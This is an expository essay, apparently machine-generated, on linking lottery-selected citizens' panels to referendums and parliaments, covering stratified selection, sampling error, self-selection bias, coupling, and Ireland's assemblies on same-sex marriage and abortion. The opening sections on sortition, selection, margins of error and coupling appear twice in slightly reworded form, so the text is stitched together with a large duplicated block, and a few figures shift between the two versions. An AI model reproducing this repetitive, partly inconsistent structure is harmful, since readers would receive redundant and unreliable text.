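# Joining randomly selected citizen panels to mass votes and standing institutions

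## Why join a small random panel to a mass vote or a parliament

Sortition means choosing people by lottery for a public task. Ancient Athens filled most of its offices this way, and courts in common-law countries still use it to find jurors. In recent decades governments have also used it to form panels of ordinary residents who hear evidence on a policy question, discuss it and write recommendations. The larger panels, called citizens' assemblies, usually have 25 to 160 members and meet over several days or weekends. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) reported in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* that more than 40 organisations were running such assemblies in over 25 countries.

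A panel usually can't make binding decisions on its own, so some governments have tied panels to a body that can. Ireland has held referendums on recommendations from its citizens' assemblies. The US state of Oregon has sent voters a panel's findings on a ballot measure before the vote, and Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium, has a permanent citizens' council that works with its parliament. The idea has also come up for artificial intelligence safety requirements, because a rule such as a limit on acceptable risk requires technical study to write and also determines how much danger everyone else has to live with. A panel might study the issue and an electorate or parliament might provide the authority, provided the two can be joined without weakening either.

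### From the invitation to the report

Most panels begin with a two-stage lottery. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė (2020) found this method in 59 per cent of the 282 panels they compared for the OECD, which were held between 1986 and 2019. Organisers first pick names or households at random from a register and post invitations, at least 2,000 for a small town and around 30,000 for a country. This excludes anyone missing from the register, who may include residents without citizenship or people with no fixed address. Organisers also have to plan where to send the letters. According to *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025), the organisers of a German national assembly on nutrition wanted to send 20,000 letters to no more than 80 municipalities and still give every resident the same chance of getting one.

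Kübler and Rochat (2024), in *Nonparticipation in democratic assemblies*, report that usually well below 10 per cent of the people invited agree at first, and those who accept differ from those who don't. University graduates, for example, volunteer more readily. A second draw, from those who accept, corrects for this with quotas, so that a panel of 40 might have to contain between 19 and 21 women, with similar limits for age, education and place of residence. This method, called stratified selection, is a lottery within limits that make the group resemble the population on chosen characteristics.

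Quotas give volunteers unequal chances of selection. Suppose graduates make up 30 per cent of a population but 150 of the 200 volunteers. A panel of 40 then needs 12 graduates and 28 others, so each graduate has an 8 per cent chance of a seat and each of the 50 non-graduates has a 56 per cent chance. With half a dozen quotas, the differences become hard to see and can grow extreme. In one real case that Flanigan and colleagues examined, with 110 seats and 1,727 volunteers, the selection software then in use gave some people at most a 0.03 per cent chance, against an average of 6.4 per cent. Their algorithm raises the lowest chance as far as the quotas permit, which in that case was 2.6 per cent.

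About a fifth of panels skip the postal stage. Instead, a polling company recruits people directly until the group matches the census, as one did for the Irish assemblies.

Panel members spend the first part of their time learning. An independent team picks the experts and reading material, and in 35 per cent of the panels in the OECD collection, members could also request information or speakers. They then discuss the options in moderated groups, look for common ground and write a report of their collective view for the authority that commissioned the panel. The average panel met for 3.7 full days spread over six or seven weeks. Under the OECD's guidance, the authority should respond to the panel's recommendations and report on what it does about them, but the vast majority of panels are purely advisory.

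### Depth without breadth, and the reverse

Panel members get several days to work on one issue, with people available to answer their questions, which voters almost never have. There is decent evidence that members use this opportunity. Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues (2025), in *The Good Council*, studied an Austrian assembly of 50 people who met over six weekends in 2024 to discuss the distribution of wealth and give away 25 million euros of an heiress's money. Because a lottery decided which volunteers got seats, the researchers could compare members with volunteers who missed out, and so separate the effect of taking part from that of choosing to volunteer. Members learned a good deal about how wealth is distributed, and they converged on particular tax designs, including an allowance of one million euros. They did not become more confident in their own political influence, which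 the researchers suspect is because the assembly was private and had no tie to any public institution.

A panel is small and lacks public authorisation, since nobody outside the room voted for its members or can vote them out. In a referendum, every eligible voter can take part on equal terms, and the result carries the authority of the whole electorate. But a voter with one ballot among millions has little reason to spend four days on the subject, and by polling day the choice is usually yes or no on a text that voters cannot amend.

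An alternative to a small panel is to let everyone deliberate. Around 80 per cent of Swiss municipalities do something close to this through local assemblies, where all citizens may speak, propose amendments and vote on binding decisions. In the three municipalities that Kübler and Rochat studied, average turnout is 4 to 5 per cent. A meeting with that turnout involves far fewer people than a referendum, and it has no quotas to correct for who stays at home.

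Parliaments have authority, staff and time, and their committees can examine a bill line by line. But Carolyn Hendriks (2015), in *Coupling citizens and elites in deliberative systems*, points out that citizens are cut off from much of this discussion. Committees tend to hear from experts and organised groups. People whose interests no group represents seldom appear, and a panel selected by lot is one way to include them.

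### Why a panel cannot stand in for a vote

It is tempting to treat a panel as a very small referendum, and some arithmetic shows why this fails. If *n* people come from a large population by simple random sampling, and a share *p* of the population favours a proposal, then in 95 per cent of samples the share in favour will lie within about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

of the true figure. For an evenly split population *p* is 0.5. With 99 people, the number of ordinary citizens on Ireland's assembly on abortion, the margin is 9.8 percentage points either way. With 24, about the size of an Oregon review panel, it is 20 points. A margin of one point would take some 9,600 people, who could not hold a discussion.

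A small random panel can oppose a proposal that most of the population supports. Suppose 55 per cent of the population favours a proposal, a clear win in most referendums. A random group of 99 would have a majority against it about one time in six. A group of 24 would have a majority against it about a quarter of the time and would tie roughly one time in seven.

Stratified selection narrows these margins a little where opinion follows age, education or the other quota characteristics. It does much less about refusal, which is the larger problem. If 6 per cent of supporters in an evenly split population accept the invitation but only 4 per cent of opponents do, the pool of volunteers will be 60 per cent supporters. On average, so will any panel selected from it, whether it has 24 members or 2,400, because a larger panel reduces random error but not this bias.

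*Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) formalises the problem by assigning each person *i* a probability *q<sub>i</sub>* of accepting an invitation. If organisers knew these probabilities, they could compensate for the differences, in effect by making a volunteer from the 4 per cent group one and a half times as likely to get a seat as a volunteer from the 6 per cent group. In practice, they have to estimate the probabilities from recorded characteristics, which rarely include opinions on the question at hand.

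Austrian evidence suggests that panel members can differ from the public in ways that demographic quotas miss. The assembly on wealth matched the population closely on its quotas, but Disslbacher and colleagues found its members more politically engaged and more favourable to redistribution than the public. In another Austrian field experiment, *Representative Personalities*, Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues (2024) found that people who accepted a standard invitation differed from the population in locus of control, which censuses don't record. Locus of control is the extent to which people believe that their own actions determine what happens to them.

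Organisers can also set quotas for opinions, though someone has to decide which opinions count. Climate Assembly UK, a national panel of 2020, balanced its members by how worried they were about climate change, while the French climate convention of 2019–20 used only demographic quotas. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė see the case for opinion quotas on contested topics but warn that they can look like an attempt to rig the result.

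A more basic reason not to read a panel's final vote as a forecast is that its members have spent days on the evidence and the electorate hasn't. At best, the vote estimates, with all the error just described, what the public would think after the same experience. That is worth knowing, but it doesn't measure what the public thinks now, and only a mass vote establishes what the public has agreed to.

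### Coupling

If neither body can do the other's work, the practical problem is how to connect them. A coupling is a rule or settled practice that brings one body's result into another's decision. It is tight if the second body must act on the result or respond to it, and loose if the second body may ignore the result.

The word "coupling" comes from writing on "deliberative systems", which treats public discussion as a division of labour among parliaments, courts, media, campaigns and panels. Mansbridge and colleagues (2012), in the opening chapter of *Deliberative Systems*, argue that no single forum has to ensure on its own that decisions are good and legitimate. Their ideal is a loosely coupled system. They argue that when the parts are too tightly coupled, they stop correcting one another, as happened when no institution took up the arguments against interning Japanese-Americans during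 the Second World War. When the parts are decoupled, good reasons that emerge in one place never reach the others.

Yannis Papadopoulos, in a later chapter of the same book, thinks that panels suffer from the second failure, and he wants them tied more closely to formal decisions. One option he raises is letting panels contribute proposals to legislation and requiring the authorities to explain publicly any substantial departure from them. I think his view is mostly compatible with that of Mansbridge and colleagues, though the two appear to disagree.

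## Why join a small random panel to a mass vote or a parliament

Sortition means choosing people for a public task by lottery. Ancient Athens filled most of its offices this way, and courts in common-law countries still use it to find jurors. Over the past few decades, governments have also used it to form panels of ordinary residents who hear evidence on a policy question, discuss it and write recommendations. The larger panels, called citizens' assemblies, usually have 25 to 160 members and meet over several days or weekends. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) reported that more than 40 organisations were running such assemblies in over 25 countries.

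A panel usually can't make binding decisions on its own, so some governments have tied panels to a body that can. Ireland has held referendums on what its assemblies recommended. The US state of Oregon has sent a panel's findings to voters before they vote on a ballot measure, and Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium, has a permanent citizens' council that works with its parliament. The same idea has come up for artificial intelligence safety requirements. Writing a rule such as a limit on acceptable risk takes technical study, and the rule also determines how much danger everyone else is exposed to. A panel might study the question, and an electorate or a parliament might then authorize the rule.

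### From the invitation to the report

Most panels begin with a lottery in two stages. The OECD report *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, 2020) found this method in 59 per cent of the 282 panels it compared, which were held between 1986 and 2019. The organisers first pick names or households at random from a register and send them invitations, at least 2,000 for a small town and around 30,000 for a country. This excludes anyone missing from the register, which can mean residents without citizenship or people with no fixed address. The mailing also takes planning. According to *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025), the organisers of a German national assembly on nutrition wanted to send 20,000 letters to residents of no more than 80 municipalities and still give every resident of the country the same chance of getting one.

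Kübler and Rochat (2024), in *Nonparticipation in democratic assemblies*, put the usual initial response to panel invitations at well below 10 per cent. Some groups accept more readily than others, university graduates for example, so the second draw uses quotas to correct the imbalance. A panel of 40 might have to contain between 19 and 21 women, with similar limits for age, education and place of residence. This lottery with quotas is called stratified selection, and it makes the panel resemble the population on the chosen characteristics.

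The drawback of quotas is that they give volunteers unequal chances of selection. Suppose graduates make up 30 per cent of a population but 150 of the 200 volunteers. A panel of 40 that matches the population needs 12 graduates and 28 others, so each graduate has an 8 per cent chance of a seat and each non-graduate has a 56 per cent chance. With half a dozen quotas at once, the differences can become extreme. In one real case that Flanigan and colleagues examined, with 110 seats and 1,727 volunteers, an older selection algorithm gave some people at most a 0.03 per cent chance, against an average of 6.4 per cent. Their own algorithm makes the lowest chance as high as the quotas allow, which in that case was 2.6 per cent.

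About a fifth of panels recruit in a single stage instead. Typically, a polling company recruits people directly until the group matches the census. The Irish assemblies also recruited their members in one stage.

Panel members spend the first part of their time together learning. An independent team picks the experts and the reading material, and in 35 per cent of the OECD's cases members could also request information or speakers. They then discuss the options, look for common ground and write a collective report for the authority that commissioned them. The average panel met for 3.7 full days spread over six or seven weeks. Under the OECD's guidance, the authority should answer the recommendations and report on what it does about them, but the vast majority of panels are purely advisory.

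### Depth without breadth, and the reverse

Panel members have several days to work on one issue and people on hand to answer their questions, which voters almost never have. There is decent evidence that they use this opportunity. *The Good Council* (Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues, 2025) studied an Austrian assembly of 50 people who met over six weekends in 2024 to discuss the distribution of wealth and give away 25 million euros of an heiress's money. A lottery decided which volunteers got seats, so the researchers could compare members with volunteers who missed out and separate the effect of taking part from that of being the sort of person who volunteers. Members learned a good deal about wealth inequality and converged on particular tax designs, including an allowance of one million euros. They did not become more confident in their own political influence. The researchers think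 this may be because the assembly was private and had no tie to any public institution.

A panel lacks numbers and authorisation. The public did not elect its members and cannot vote them out. In a referendum, every eligible voter can take part on equal terms, and the result carries the authority of the whole electorate. But a voter with one ballot among millions has little reason to spend four days studying the subject, and by polling day the choice has usually narrowed to yes or no on a text that voters cannot amend.

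In around 80 per cent of Swiss municipalities, all citizens may attend a local assembly, speak, propose amendments and vote on binding decisions. Average turnout is 4 to 5 per cent in the three municipalities that Kübler and Rochat studied. An open meeting with that turnout reaches far fewer citizens than a referendum typically does, and it has no quotas to correct for differences between those who attend and those who stay at home.

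Parliaments have authority, staff and time, and their committees can examine a bill line by line. But Carolyn Hendriks (2015), in *Coupling citizens and elites in deliberative systems*, points out that much of this discussion is inaccessible to citizens. Committees mostly hear from experts and affected groups. They seldom hear from people whose interests nobody has organised, and a lottery is one way to include those people.

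### Why a panel cannot stand in for a vote

It is tempting to treat a panel as a very small referendum, and some arithmetic shows why this fails. If *n* people come from a large population by simple random sampling, and a share *p* of the population favours a proposal, then in about 95 per cent of samples the share in favour will lie within

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

of the true figure. For an evenly split population *p* is 0.5. With 99 people, the number of ordinary citizens on Ireland's assembly on abortion, the margin is about 10 percentage points either way. With 24, about the size of an Oregon review panel, it is about 20. A margin of one point would take some 9,600 people, who could not hold a discussion.

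A small random panel can get the winner wrong. If 55 per cent of the population favours a proposal, a clear win in most referendums, a random panel of 99 would still have a majority against it about one time in six. A panel of 24 would have a majority against it about a quarter of the time, and would tie about one time in seven.

Stratified selection narrows these margins a little where opinion follows age, education or the other quota characteristics. It does much less to correct for refusal, which is the larger problem. If 6 per cent of supporters in an evenly split population accept the invitation but only 4 per cent of opponents do, 60 per cent of the volunteers will be supporters. A panel drawn from those volunteers by plain lottery will, on average, also be 60 per cent supporters, whether it has 24 members or 2,400, because a larger sample reduces random error but not this bias.

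*Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) formalises the problem by assigning each person *i* a probability *qᵢ* of accepting an invitation. If organisers knew these probabilities, they could compensate, in effect by making a volunteer from the 4 per cent group one and a half times as likely to get a seat as a volunteer from the 6 per cent group. In practice, they have to estimate the probabilities from characteristics they have on record, which rarely include opinions on the question at hand.

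Austrian evidence suggests that demographic quotas do not ensure that a panel is representative. The assembly on wealth closely matched the population on these quotas, but Disslbacher and colleagues found its members more politically engaged and more favourable to redistribution than the public. In another Austrian field experiment, Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues (2024), in *Representative Personalities*, found that people who accepted a standard invitation differed from the population in a trait that censuses do not record, locus of control, which is the extent to which a person believes that their own actions determine what happens to them.

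Organisers can set quotas for opinions too. Climate Assembly UK, a national panel held in 2020, balanced its members by how worried they were about climate change, while the French climate convention of 2019–20 used only demographic quotas. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė see a case for opinion quotas in some circumstances but warn that they can look like an attempt to rig the result.

A more basic reason not to read a panel's final vote as a forecast is that its members have spent days on the evidence and the electorate hasn't. At best, the vote estimates, with all the error just described, what the public would think after the same experience. That is worth knowing, but it doesn't measure what the public thinks now or show that the public has agreed to anything.

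### Coupling

If neither body can do the other's work, the practical problem is how to connect them. A coupling is a rule or established practice for using one body's result in another body's decision. The coupling is tight if the receiving body must act on the result or respond to it, and loose if it may ignore the result.

Writing on "deliberative systems" treats public discussion as a division of labour among parliaments, courts, media, campaigns and panels. Mansbridge and colleagues (2012), in the opening chapter of *Deliberative Systems*, argue that no single forum has to ensure by itself that decisions are made well and legitimately. Their ideal is a loosely coupled system. When the parts are too tightly coupled, they stop correcting one another, as in the internment of Japanese-Americans during the Second World War, when no institution took up the better argument. When the parts are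 decoupled, good reasons that emerge in one place never reach the others.

In a later chapter of the same book, Yannis Papadopoulos worries more about panels being ignored, and he wants to link them more tightly to formal decisions. One option he raises is to let panels feed proposals into legislation and require the authorities to explain publicly any substantial departure from them. His position is mostly compatible with that of Mansbridge and colleagues, who fear a system in which people in every institution think alike. A duty to respond, meaning a legal obligation to answer each recommendation and give reasons for any rejection, is a tight coupling under the definition above, but it still leaves a parliament free to disagree.

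There is little data on how often authorities ignore panels that have no such protection. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found data on uptake, the extent to which recommendations change what an authority does, for only 55 cases. In three quarters of those, the authority had carried out more than half of the recommendations, and in six it had carried out none. Authorities probably keep better records when they have acted on the recommendations, so the average panel may well do worse.

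A formal link doesn't guarantee attention either. In 2012 the Public Accounts Committee of the New South Wales parliament, in Australia, attached two citizens' juries to its inquiry into energy, one in Sydney and one in the country town of Tamworth. The 54 jurors met four or five times over ten weeks, and the committee considered both juries' reports when writing its own. Hendriks, who studied the case, calls this "designed coupling" and judges that it strengthened both bodies. But in her 2016 summary of the study she gives much of the credit to the committee's chair, who started the process, kept his colleagues informed and encouraged them to meet the jurors. Under an indifferent chair, the committee might not have read the juries' reports. One case can't show how much the result depended on the chair rather than the formal link.

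### Five tasks

"Tight" and "loose" describe how strongly a panel is linked to a mass vote or parliament, but not who does what. Any such arrangement has to divide up five tasks: setting the question, drafting an answer, informing the people who will decide, making the decision binding (which takes a body with authority), and checking afterwards whether the authorities have done what was decided.

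| Task | Ireland | Oregon | Ostbelgien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the question | Parliament | Sponsors of a ballot measure | Permanent citizens' council |
| Drafting the answer | Panel recommends; government and parliament write the legal text | Sponsors of the measure | Panel convened for the topic |
| Informing others | Public bodies, campaigns and media, with the panel's report to draw on | Panel, in a short statement for the official voters' pamphlet | Panel, in meetings with members of parliament |
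| Making the decision binding | Electorate | Electorate | Parliament |
| Following up | Government and parliament | Legislature and state agencies | Permanent citizens' council |

The panels in Oregon, Ireland and Ostbelgien make no binding decisions, but their jobs otherwise have little in common. Oregon's panel reviews a measure but cannot change its wording. Ireland's assemblies could propose a change to the constitution, but before a proposal reached the ballot it had to pass a gatekeeper, a person or body that decides whether a recommendation goes further and in what wording. Ostbelgien is the only one of the three where citizens chosen by lot also pick the topic and later check what happened to the recommendations.

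## A panel recommends and the whole electorate decides: Ireland on marriage and abortion

In May 2015 Irish voters changed their constitution to let same-sex couples marry, and in May 2018 they removed its ban on abortion. A panel had recommended each change, 25 months before the marriage vote and 13 months before the abortion vote. Supporters of citizen panels often cite Ireland as proof that a small group chosen mostly by lot can prepare a decision for a whole country. The sequence of events is well documented, but it is much harder to establish how much the panels influenced the results.

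### Why these questions went to the voters

Ireland can change its constitution only by referendum. In September 2017 Mary Laffoy, the Supreme Court judge who chaired the panel on abortion, told a committee of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, that the people are "the ultimate decision-makers" on what the constitution contains (Oireachtas 2017).

The constitution had restricted abortion since 1983, when voters approved the Eighth Amendment, which inserted Article 40.3.3. Carolan (2017), in *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly*, quotes the article, in which the state acknowledges the right to life of the unborn and the equal right to life of the mother. While it stood, parliament could legalise abortion in only a very few circumstances.

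The need for an amendment was less clear for marriage. The constitution protected marriage and the family founded on it, and the courts had always understood marriage to mean a union of a man and a woman. Parliament could have tried to allow same-sex marriage through an ordinary law, but amending the constitution removed the risk that a court would strike that law down.

Irish voters cannot call a referendum. A constitutional amendment begins as a bill in the Dáil, the lower house, and both houses consider it before it goes to the people. A government with a working majority can therefore stop a panel's recommendation by doing nothing. To guard against this, the government promised to respond to each report from the panel on marriage within four months and to arrange a debate on it in parliament. If the government accepted a recommendation to change the constitution, it would also give a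 timeframe for the referendum.

### Marriage: one weekend, then two years

The panel on marriage was the Convention on the Constitution, which sat from 2012 to 2014 and also considered other parts of the constitution. It had 66 citizens, 33 politicians and an independent chair, Tom Arnold. A polling company picked the citizens at random from the electoral register, balancing them by gender, age, region, social class and occupation (Convention on the Constitution, 2013, third report). The parties in the Oireachtas nominated politicians in proportion to their strength there, and each party in the Northern Ireland Assembly could send one representative.

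Members spent one weekend on same-sex marriage, 13 and 14 April 2013. On Saturday they heard from three barristers and an expert in family therapy. Three groups then argued for change, and three, including the Irish Catholic Bishops' Conference, argued against it. Members discussed the presentations at small tables. On Sunday morning they reviewed a draft ballot paper, limited it to questions directly about marriage, and voted before lunch.

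Members favoured changing the constitution by 79 votes to 19, with one expressing no opinion. At most 33 of the 79 votes came from politicians, so at least two thirds of the citizens must also have voted for change. Members voted 78 to 17 for a directive amendment, under which the state "shall" provide for same-sex marriage, over a permissive one, under which it "may". The permissive form would have let a later parliament decide that no such law was desirable. They also voted 81 to 12 to ask for new laws on the parentage and guardianship of children to go with the change.

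The Oireachtas received the report on 2 July 2013. On 5 November the cabinet agreed to hold a referendum by mid-2015, and the justice minister explained the decision to the Dáil on 17 December, in a debate the Oireachtas published as *Third Report of the Constitutional Convention* (2013). He wanted to pass legislation on children and families first. He argued that Ireland needed it regardless of what happened on marriage, and he expected opponents to claim that the referendum was really about children. Sinn Féin, an opposition party that had delegates at the Convention, wanted an earlier date but accepted that the legislation would come first.

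The referendum took place on 22 May 2015, and 62 per cent voted Yes. It came 25 months after the Convention's vote and about 18 months after the cabinet agreed to hold it. The Convention had settled the direction of the change, but the government chose the date and the wording. The text on the ballot provided that two people may marry in accordance with law, whatever their sex, which differed from both of the Convention's models.

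### Abortion: five weekends and four ballots

The second panel grew out of coalition politics. Fine Gael, the largest party after the 2016 election, had promised a citizens' assembly in its manifesto. It also needed the support of Katherine Zappone, an independent member of the Dáil who made action on abortion a condition of joining the government. The United Nations Human Rights Committee was also pressing Ireland to act, and polls showed public support for liberalising abortion law. These pressures led the government to put abortion first on the new Citizens' Assembly's list of five topics, according to *'Systematizing' constitutional deliberation* (Farrell, Suiter and Harris, 2018).

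This time all 99 members, apart from the chair, were ordinary citizens. Farrell, Suiter and Harris think the government probably left politicians out because many of them preferred to avoid the issue of abortion. Recruiters from the polling company Red C went door to door to fill quotas for sex, age, social class and region. According to *When mini-publics and maxi-publics coincide* (Farrell, Suiter and colleagues, 2020), they turned away anyone who had campaigned on one of the Assembly's topics or intended to. Members received no fee and many dropped out, so Red C had to recruit 152 people in all over the Assembly's 15 months.

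Members spent five weekends on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017. They sat at tables of seven or eight with a trained facilitator and a note-taker, and changed tables between weekends. Twenty-five experts spoke to them on law, medicine and ethics. Laffoy chose speakers she judged could give impartial information, except on ethics, where she invited speakers from opposing sides to respond to each other. Members could ask for more information, and most of the second and third weekends went to answering their requests, on subjects such as rape, fatal foetal abnormalities and the experience of Irish women who travelled to Britain. At the fourth weekend they heard from six women affected by the Eighth Amendment and from 17 advocacy and representative groups.

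Laffoy had planned four weekends. In January 2017 she added a fifth so that members would have time to work on the wording of the ballot papers as well as to vote. They voted in secret on 22 and 23 April, in a sequence in which each result determined the next question. The Citizens' Assembly (2017) published these results:

| Ballot | What the majority chose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not to retain Article 40.3.3 in full | 79 to 12 (87%) |
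| 2 | To replace or amend the article, instead of deleting it | 50 to 39 (56%) |
| 3 | To let parliament legislate on abortion, instead of dealing with it directly in the constitution | 51 to 38 (57%) |
| 4B | To make abortion lawful without restriction as to reasons | 64% |

Despite the large majority on the first ballot, members were closely divided over what should follow. The 12 who wanted to keep the article probably preferred replacing it to deleting it. If they all voted for replacement on the second ballot, the remaining members split 39 to 38 in favour of deletion. Nobody can check this because the ballots were secret, but the majority for replacement may have depended on members who wanted no change.

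Of the 64 per cent who wanted abortion without restriction as to reasons, 48 per cent chose a limit of 12 weeks of pregnancy, 44 per cent chose 22 weeks and 8 per cent wanted no limit. These groups made up about 31, 28 and 5 per cent of everyone voting, respectively. Members also voted on specific reasons for allowing abortion. Support ranged from 99 per cent where the woman's life was at real and substantial physical risk to 72 per cent for socio-economic reasons.

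### The committee reworks the result

The Dáil agreed to set up the parliamentary committee that would receive these recommendations on 4 April 2017, more than two weeks before Assembly members voted at their last weekend on abortion. Senator Catherine Noone chaired the committee, whose members came from all parties and both houses. The Assembly delivered its report on 29 June, and the committee held its first public hearing on 20 September.

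At that hearing, Laffoy told the committee that the Assembly's recommendations were only recommendations and that the Assembly should not usurp the role of elected members. One of the committee's first problems was understanding why citizens who wanted parliament to decide had voted to replace the article rather than delete it. Asked whether the aim had been to secure parliament's power to legislate, Laffoy said she believed so, according to The Journal, an Irish news site. There was a concern that the unborn might have implied rights elsewhere in the constitution, which could leave a court to decide how far parliament could go. A clause giving the subject to parliament would make that less likely.

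On 13 December the committee instead voted for full repeal, by 14 votes to 6 with one abstention, according to a report that day by Amnesty International (2017), which campaigned for repeal. A week later the committee recommended that the article "should be repealed simpliciter", meaning deleted with nothing in its place.

The committee stayed closer to the Assembly on the law that would follow. It recommended allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons up to 12 weeks. That limit had the most support among Assembly members who wanted unrestricted access, and it was the most cautious of their three options. The committee went less far than the Assembly on later abortions. *Why the Oireachtas Committee voted for Repeal*, a summary by the pro-repeal Abortion Rights Campaign, lists risks to the woman's health and fatal foetal abnormality as the committee's main grounds. The list does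 not include significant but non-fatal abnormality, which 80 per cent of Assembly members had accepted.

The government's bill was different again, proposing to remove the article and insert a provision allowing parliament to regulate abortion by law. Palese (2018), in *The Irish abortion referendum*, an article for the Electoral Reform Society in Britain, counts this as a return to the Assembly's recommendation. The bill did return to the Assembly's structure, although the Assembly's version also mentioned any rights of the unborn and of the woman. Ministers may not have been deferring to the Assembly, since legal certainty was a good reason for such a clause whoever proposed it.

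On 9 March 2018 the Department of Health published a policy paper on how it would regulate abortion, so voters could learn what kind of law to expect. But they voted only on the constitutional change, which would allow parliament to legislate, and not on the 12-week limit. On 25 May 2018, 66 per cent voted Yes on a turnout of 64 per cent. Donegal was the only constituency with a No majority.

The abortion referendum took place 13 months after the Assembly's final ballots, about half the time the marriage referendum had taken, even though abortion had gone through an extra stage in parliament. The committee was ready in advance and finished its work in 2017, and the government did not wait for other legislation before calling the vote.

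### What the Assembly did with 13,000 submissions

Anyone could write to the Assembly between 14 October and 16 December 2016, including Irish citizens abroad and foreigners living in Ireland. About 13,075 submissions arrived, 8,092 online and 4,983 by post. The Convention on the Constitution had received 1,077 on marriage, and a barrister had summarised the main themes for its members. The Assembly's 99 members, who met at weekends, could not read 13,000 submissions, so its staff needed another method.

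Staff published about 12,200 of the submissions online, starting with those from advocacy groups, representative groups and academics. They then drew a random sample for the members. It contained 185 online submissions and 115 postal ones, according to the Irish Times article *Submissions on repeal of Eighth Amendment 'way beyond' expected*. About 62 per cent of the sample had therefore come online, the same share as in the full set. The programme included a session to discuss the sample, and staff also pointed members to every submission that told a personal story.

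The submissions also influenced who spoke. Most of the six women who described their own pregnancies had first written to the Assembly. Laffoy chose the 17 groups from those that had sent in papers, based on how directly they had addressed the Eighth Amendment and whether they had something new to add, and she tried to balance the two sides. She told the committee she regretted having to disappoint some groups.

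By the count of FAFCE, a federation of Catholic family associations that opposed abortion, 70 per cent of the sample of 300 submissions wanted to keep the Eighth Amendment and 28 per cent wanted repeal. All the postal submissions were for keeping it, as were 52 per cent of the online ones, with 45 per cent for repeal. If that count is right, the people who wrote in were much more in favour of keeping the amendment than either the Assembly or the electorate. Only 13 per cent of members who took part in the first ballot voted to keep the article in full, and 34 per cent of referendum voters voted No.

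Random sampling could not correct for who had chosen to write, and an Assembly spokeswoman told The Irish Times that many submissions followed the same template. Organised campaigns can produce thousands of these. The Assembly therefore had good reason to use the submissions as a source of arguments and witnesses rather than count them as votes. People who had written in could still reasonably feel that a vote of 79 to 12 bore no relation to what the public had sent.

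### Did the panels change how people voted?

Most of the evidence for an effect on voters comes from surveys on polling day, such as the exit polls used by Suiter (2018) in *Lessons from Ireland's recent referendums*. In both referendums, people familiar with the panel voted differently from those who were not, and people who felt they fully understood the issues were more likely to vote Yes. Close to 90 per cent said they fully understood the issues, compared with 47 per cent in an earlier referendum on children's rights that had no such panel before it.

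Elkink, Farrell and colleagues (2020), in *The death of conservative Ireland?*, tested what voters in the abortion referendum knew about the Citizens' Assembly and also asked how informed they felt. Farrell and colleagues report that the study found people with good objective knowledge of the Assembly were significantly more likely to vote Yes. They also cite work by Suiter and Theresa Reidy on several Irish referendums, which concluded that a deliberative stage before the vote can leave voters better informed.

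These findings are weaker than they first appear. The 47 per cent figure for the children's referendum covers only No voters, as Suiter acknowledges, so it can't be compared with a figure for the whole electorate. Her article gives neither the sample sizes nor the size of the differences in voting. She suggests that the panels may have raised turnout, but exit polls cover only people who voted. The figures she gives for turnout, 62.1 and 66.4 per cent, appear to be the Yes shares; turnout in 2018 was 64 per cent.

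The bigger difficulty is that people who know about a panel differ in other ways from people who don't. Suppose, for example, that half of 1,000 voters follow politics closely. Of those 500, 80 per cent have heard of the panel and 75 per cent vote Yes. Of the other 500, 40 per cent have heard of it and 55 per cent vote Yes. Suppose also that hearing of the panel changes nobody's vote, and that within each half the Yes share is the same among those who have heard of it and those who haven't. Of the 600 people who know about the panel, 410 vote Yes, or 68 per cent. Of the 400 who don't, 240 vote Yes, or 60 per cent. The poll would show an eight-point gap even though the panel had no effect.

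Researchers can adjust only for characteristics they have measured, such as age or church attendance. The influence could also run in the other direction, because someone who already meant to vote Yes had a reason to notice, remember and mention a panel of ordinary people who agreed. Exit pollsters question each voter once, after the campaign, so they can't tell whether the knowledge or the opinion came first. Researchers could test the panel's influence convincingly by giving information about it to some randomly chosen voters and comparing their votes with those of voters who weren't given it.

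Even a real effect would have had to be large to change either result. More than 16 in every 100 voters would have had to switch from Yes to No to defeat the abortion proposal, which won 66 per cent of the vote. On marriage, about 12 in every 100 would have had to switch.

An effect of that size is unlikely given public opinion before the Assembly reported. In an exit poll at the general election of February 2016, months before the Assembly existed, 46 per cent of voters placed themselves between 7 and 10 on a scale from 0 (a total ban on abortion) to 10 (abortion freely available to all women), and the average was 6.07. Around the beginning of March 2017, more than a month before the Assembly's final ballots, the company Ireland Thinks telephoned a random sample of 1,029 adults for Farrell and colleagues. It found that 38 per cent would have voted for repeal and 23 per cent against, while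 23 per cent didn't know and 16 per cent would rather not say. Among those who took a side, support was 62 per cent. Thirteen polls before the referendum averaged 65 per cent in favour, close to the final result.

### A panel that already leaned towards change

Farrell and colleagues also surveyed the members of the Assembly. On the Saturday of the third weekend, 88 members were asked whether they agreed that the constitutional position on abortion should stay as it was. Fifty-five disagreed, 25 were undecided and 8 agreed. Nine per cent of these members therefore opposed change, compared with 23 per cent of the public in the telephone survey. By the end of the fifth weekend, 75 of the 84 who answered disagreed with keeping the existing position. Most of the change came from members who had been undecided, and members without a university degree changed their views more than graduates did.

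The researchers conclude that the Assembly had a majority for reform from the outset, though they call this hypothesis only partially confirmed. They had to agree their questions with the chair and the secretariat, who did not allow a question on abortion until the third weekend, after members had heard two weekends of evidence. To judge members' starting position, the researchers relied on a broader question about whether the constitution should be changed.

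On the first Saturday, 53 per cent of the 75 members who answered this broader question agreed, 5 per cent disagreed and 41 per cent were undecided. Among the public, the figures were 52, 22 and 26 per cent. On this rough measure, the Assembly began with about the same share of people who wanted change as the country had, but it had far fewer opponents and a larger undecided group, which later moved mostly towards liberalisation.

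Farrell and colleagues suspect that conservatives declined to join. Recruiters told people what the topics would be, and media coverage of the Eighth Amendment was rising sharply in October 2016, when most recruitment took place. Someone who felt out of step with that coverage might well have refused to spend five weekends discussing abortion. As in the Austrian assembly on wealth, demographic quotas did not correct for this, and Farrell and colleagues suggest adding opinion quotas in future.

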